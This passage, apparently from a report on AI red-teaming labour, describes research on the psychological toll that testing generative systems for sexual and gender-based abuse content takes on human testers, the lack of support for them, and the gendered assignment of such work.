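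One of the two women Ren and colleagues interviewed said that her company had gradually given all red-teaming of AI-generated pornography to women. Men had done most of it at first, but some found that it affected their private lives, and those who expressed discomfort moved to other work or left. Managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one e-commerce company, so it can't show how common the practice is.

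Most companies in the study offered no formal psychological support. Testers relied on their colleagues or endured the work silently, and one felt he was adding to his colleagues' distress. This matters for managers because Kim and colleagues measured a clear rise in distress after sessions of only 45 minutes.

Experienced people can end up with distressing work even when no manager assigns it. A researcher and artist told Singh and colleagues that companies often ask civil-society groups to test their systems, especially groups that work on online gender-based violence. Companies have good reason to ask them, because their members know what to look for, but each request exposes the same people to more distressing material.
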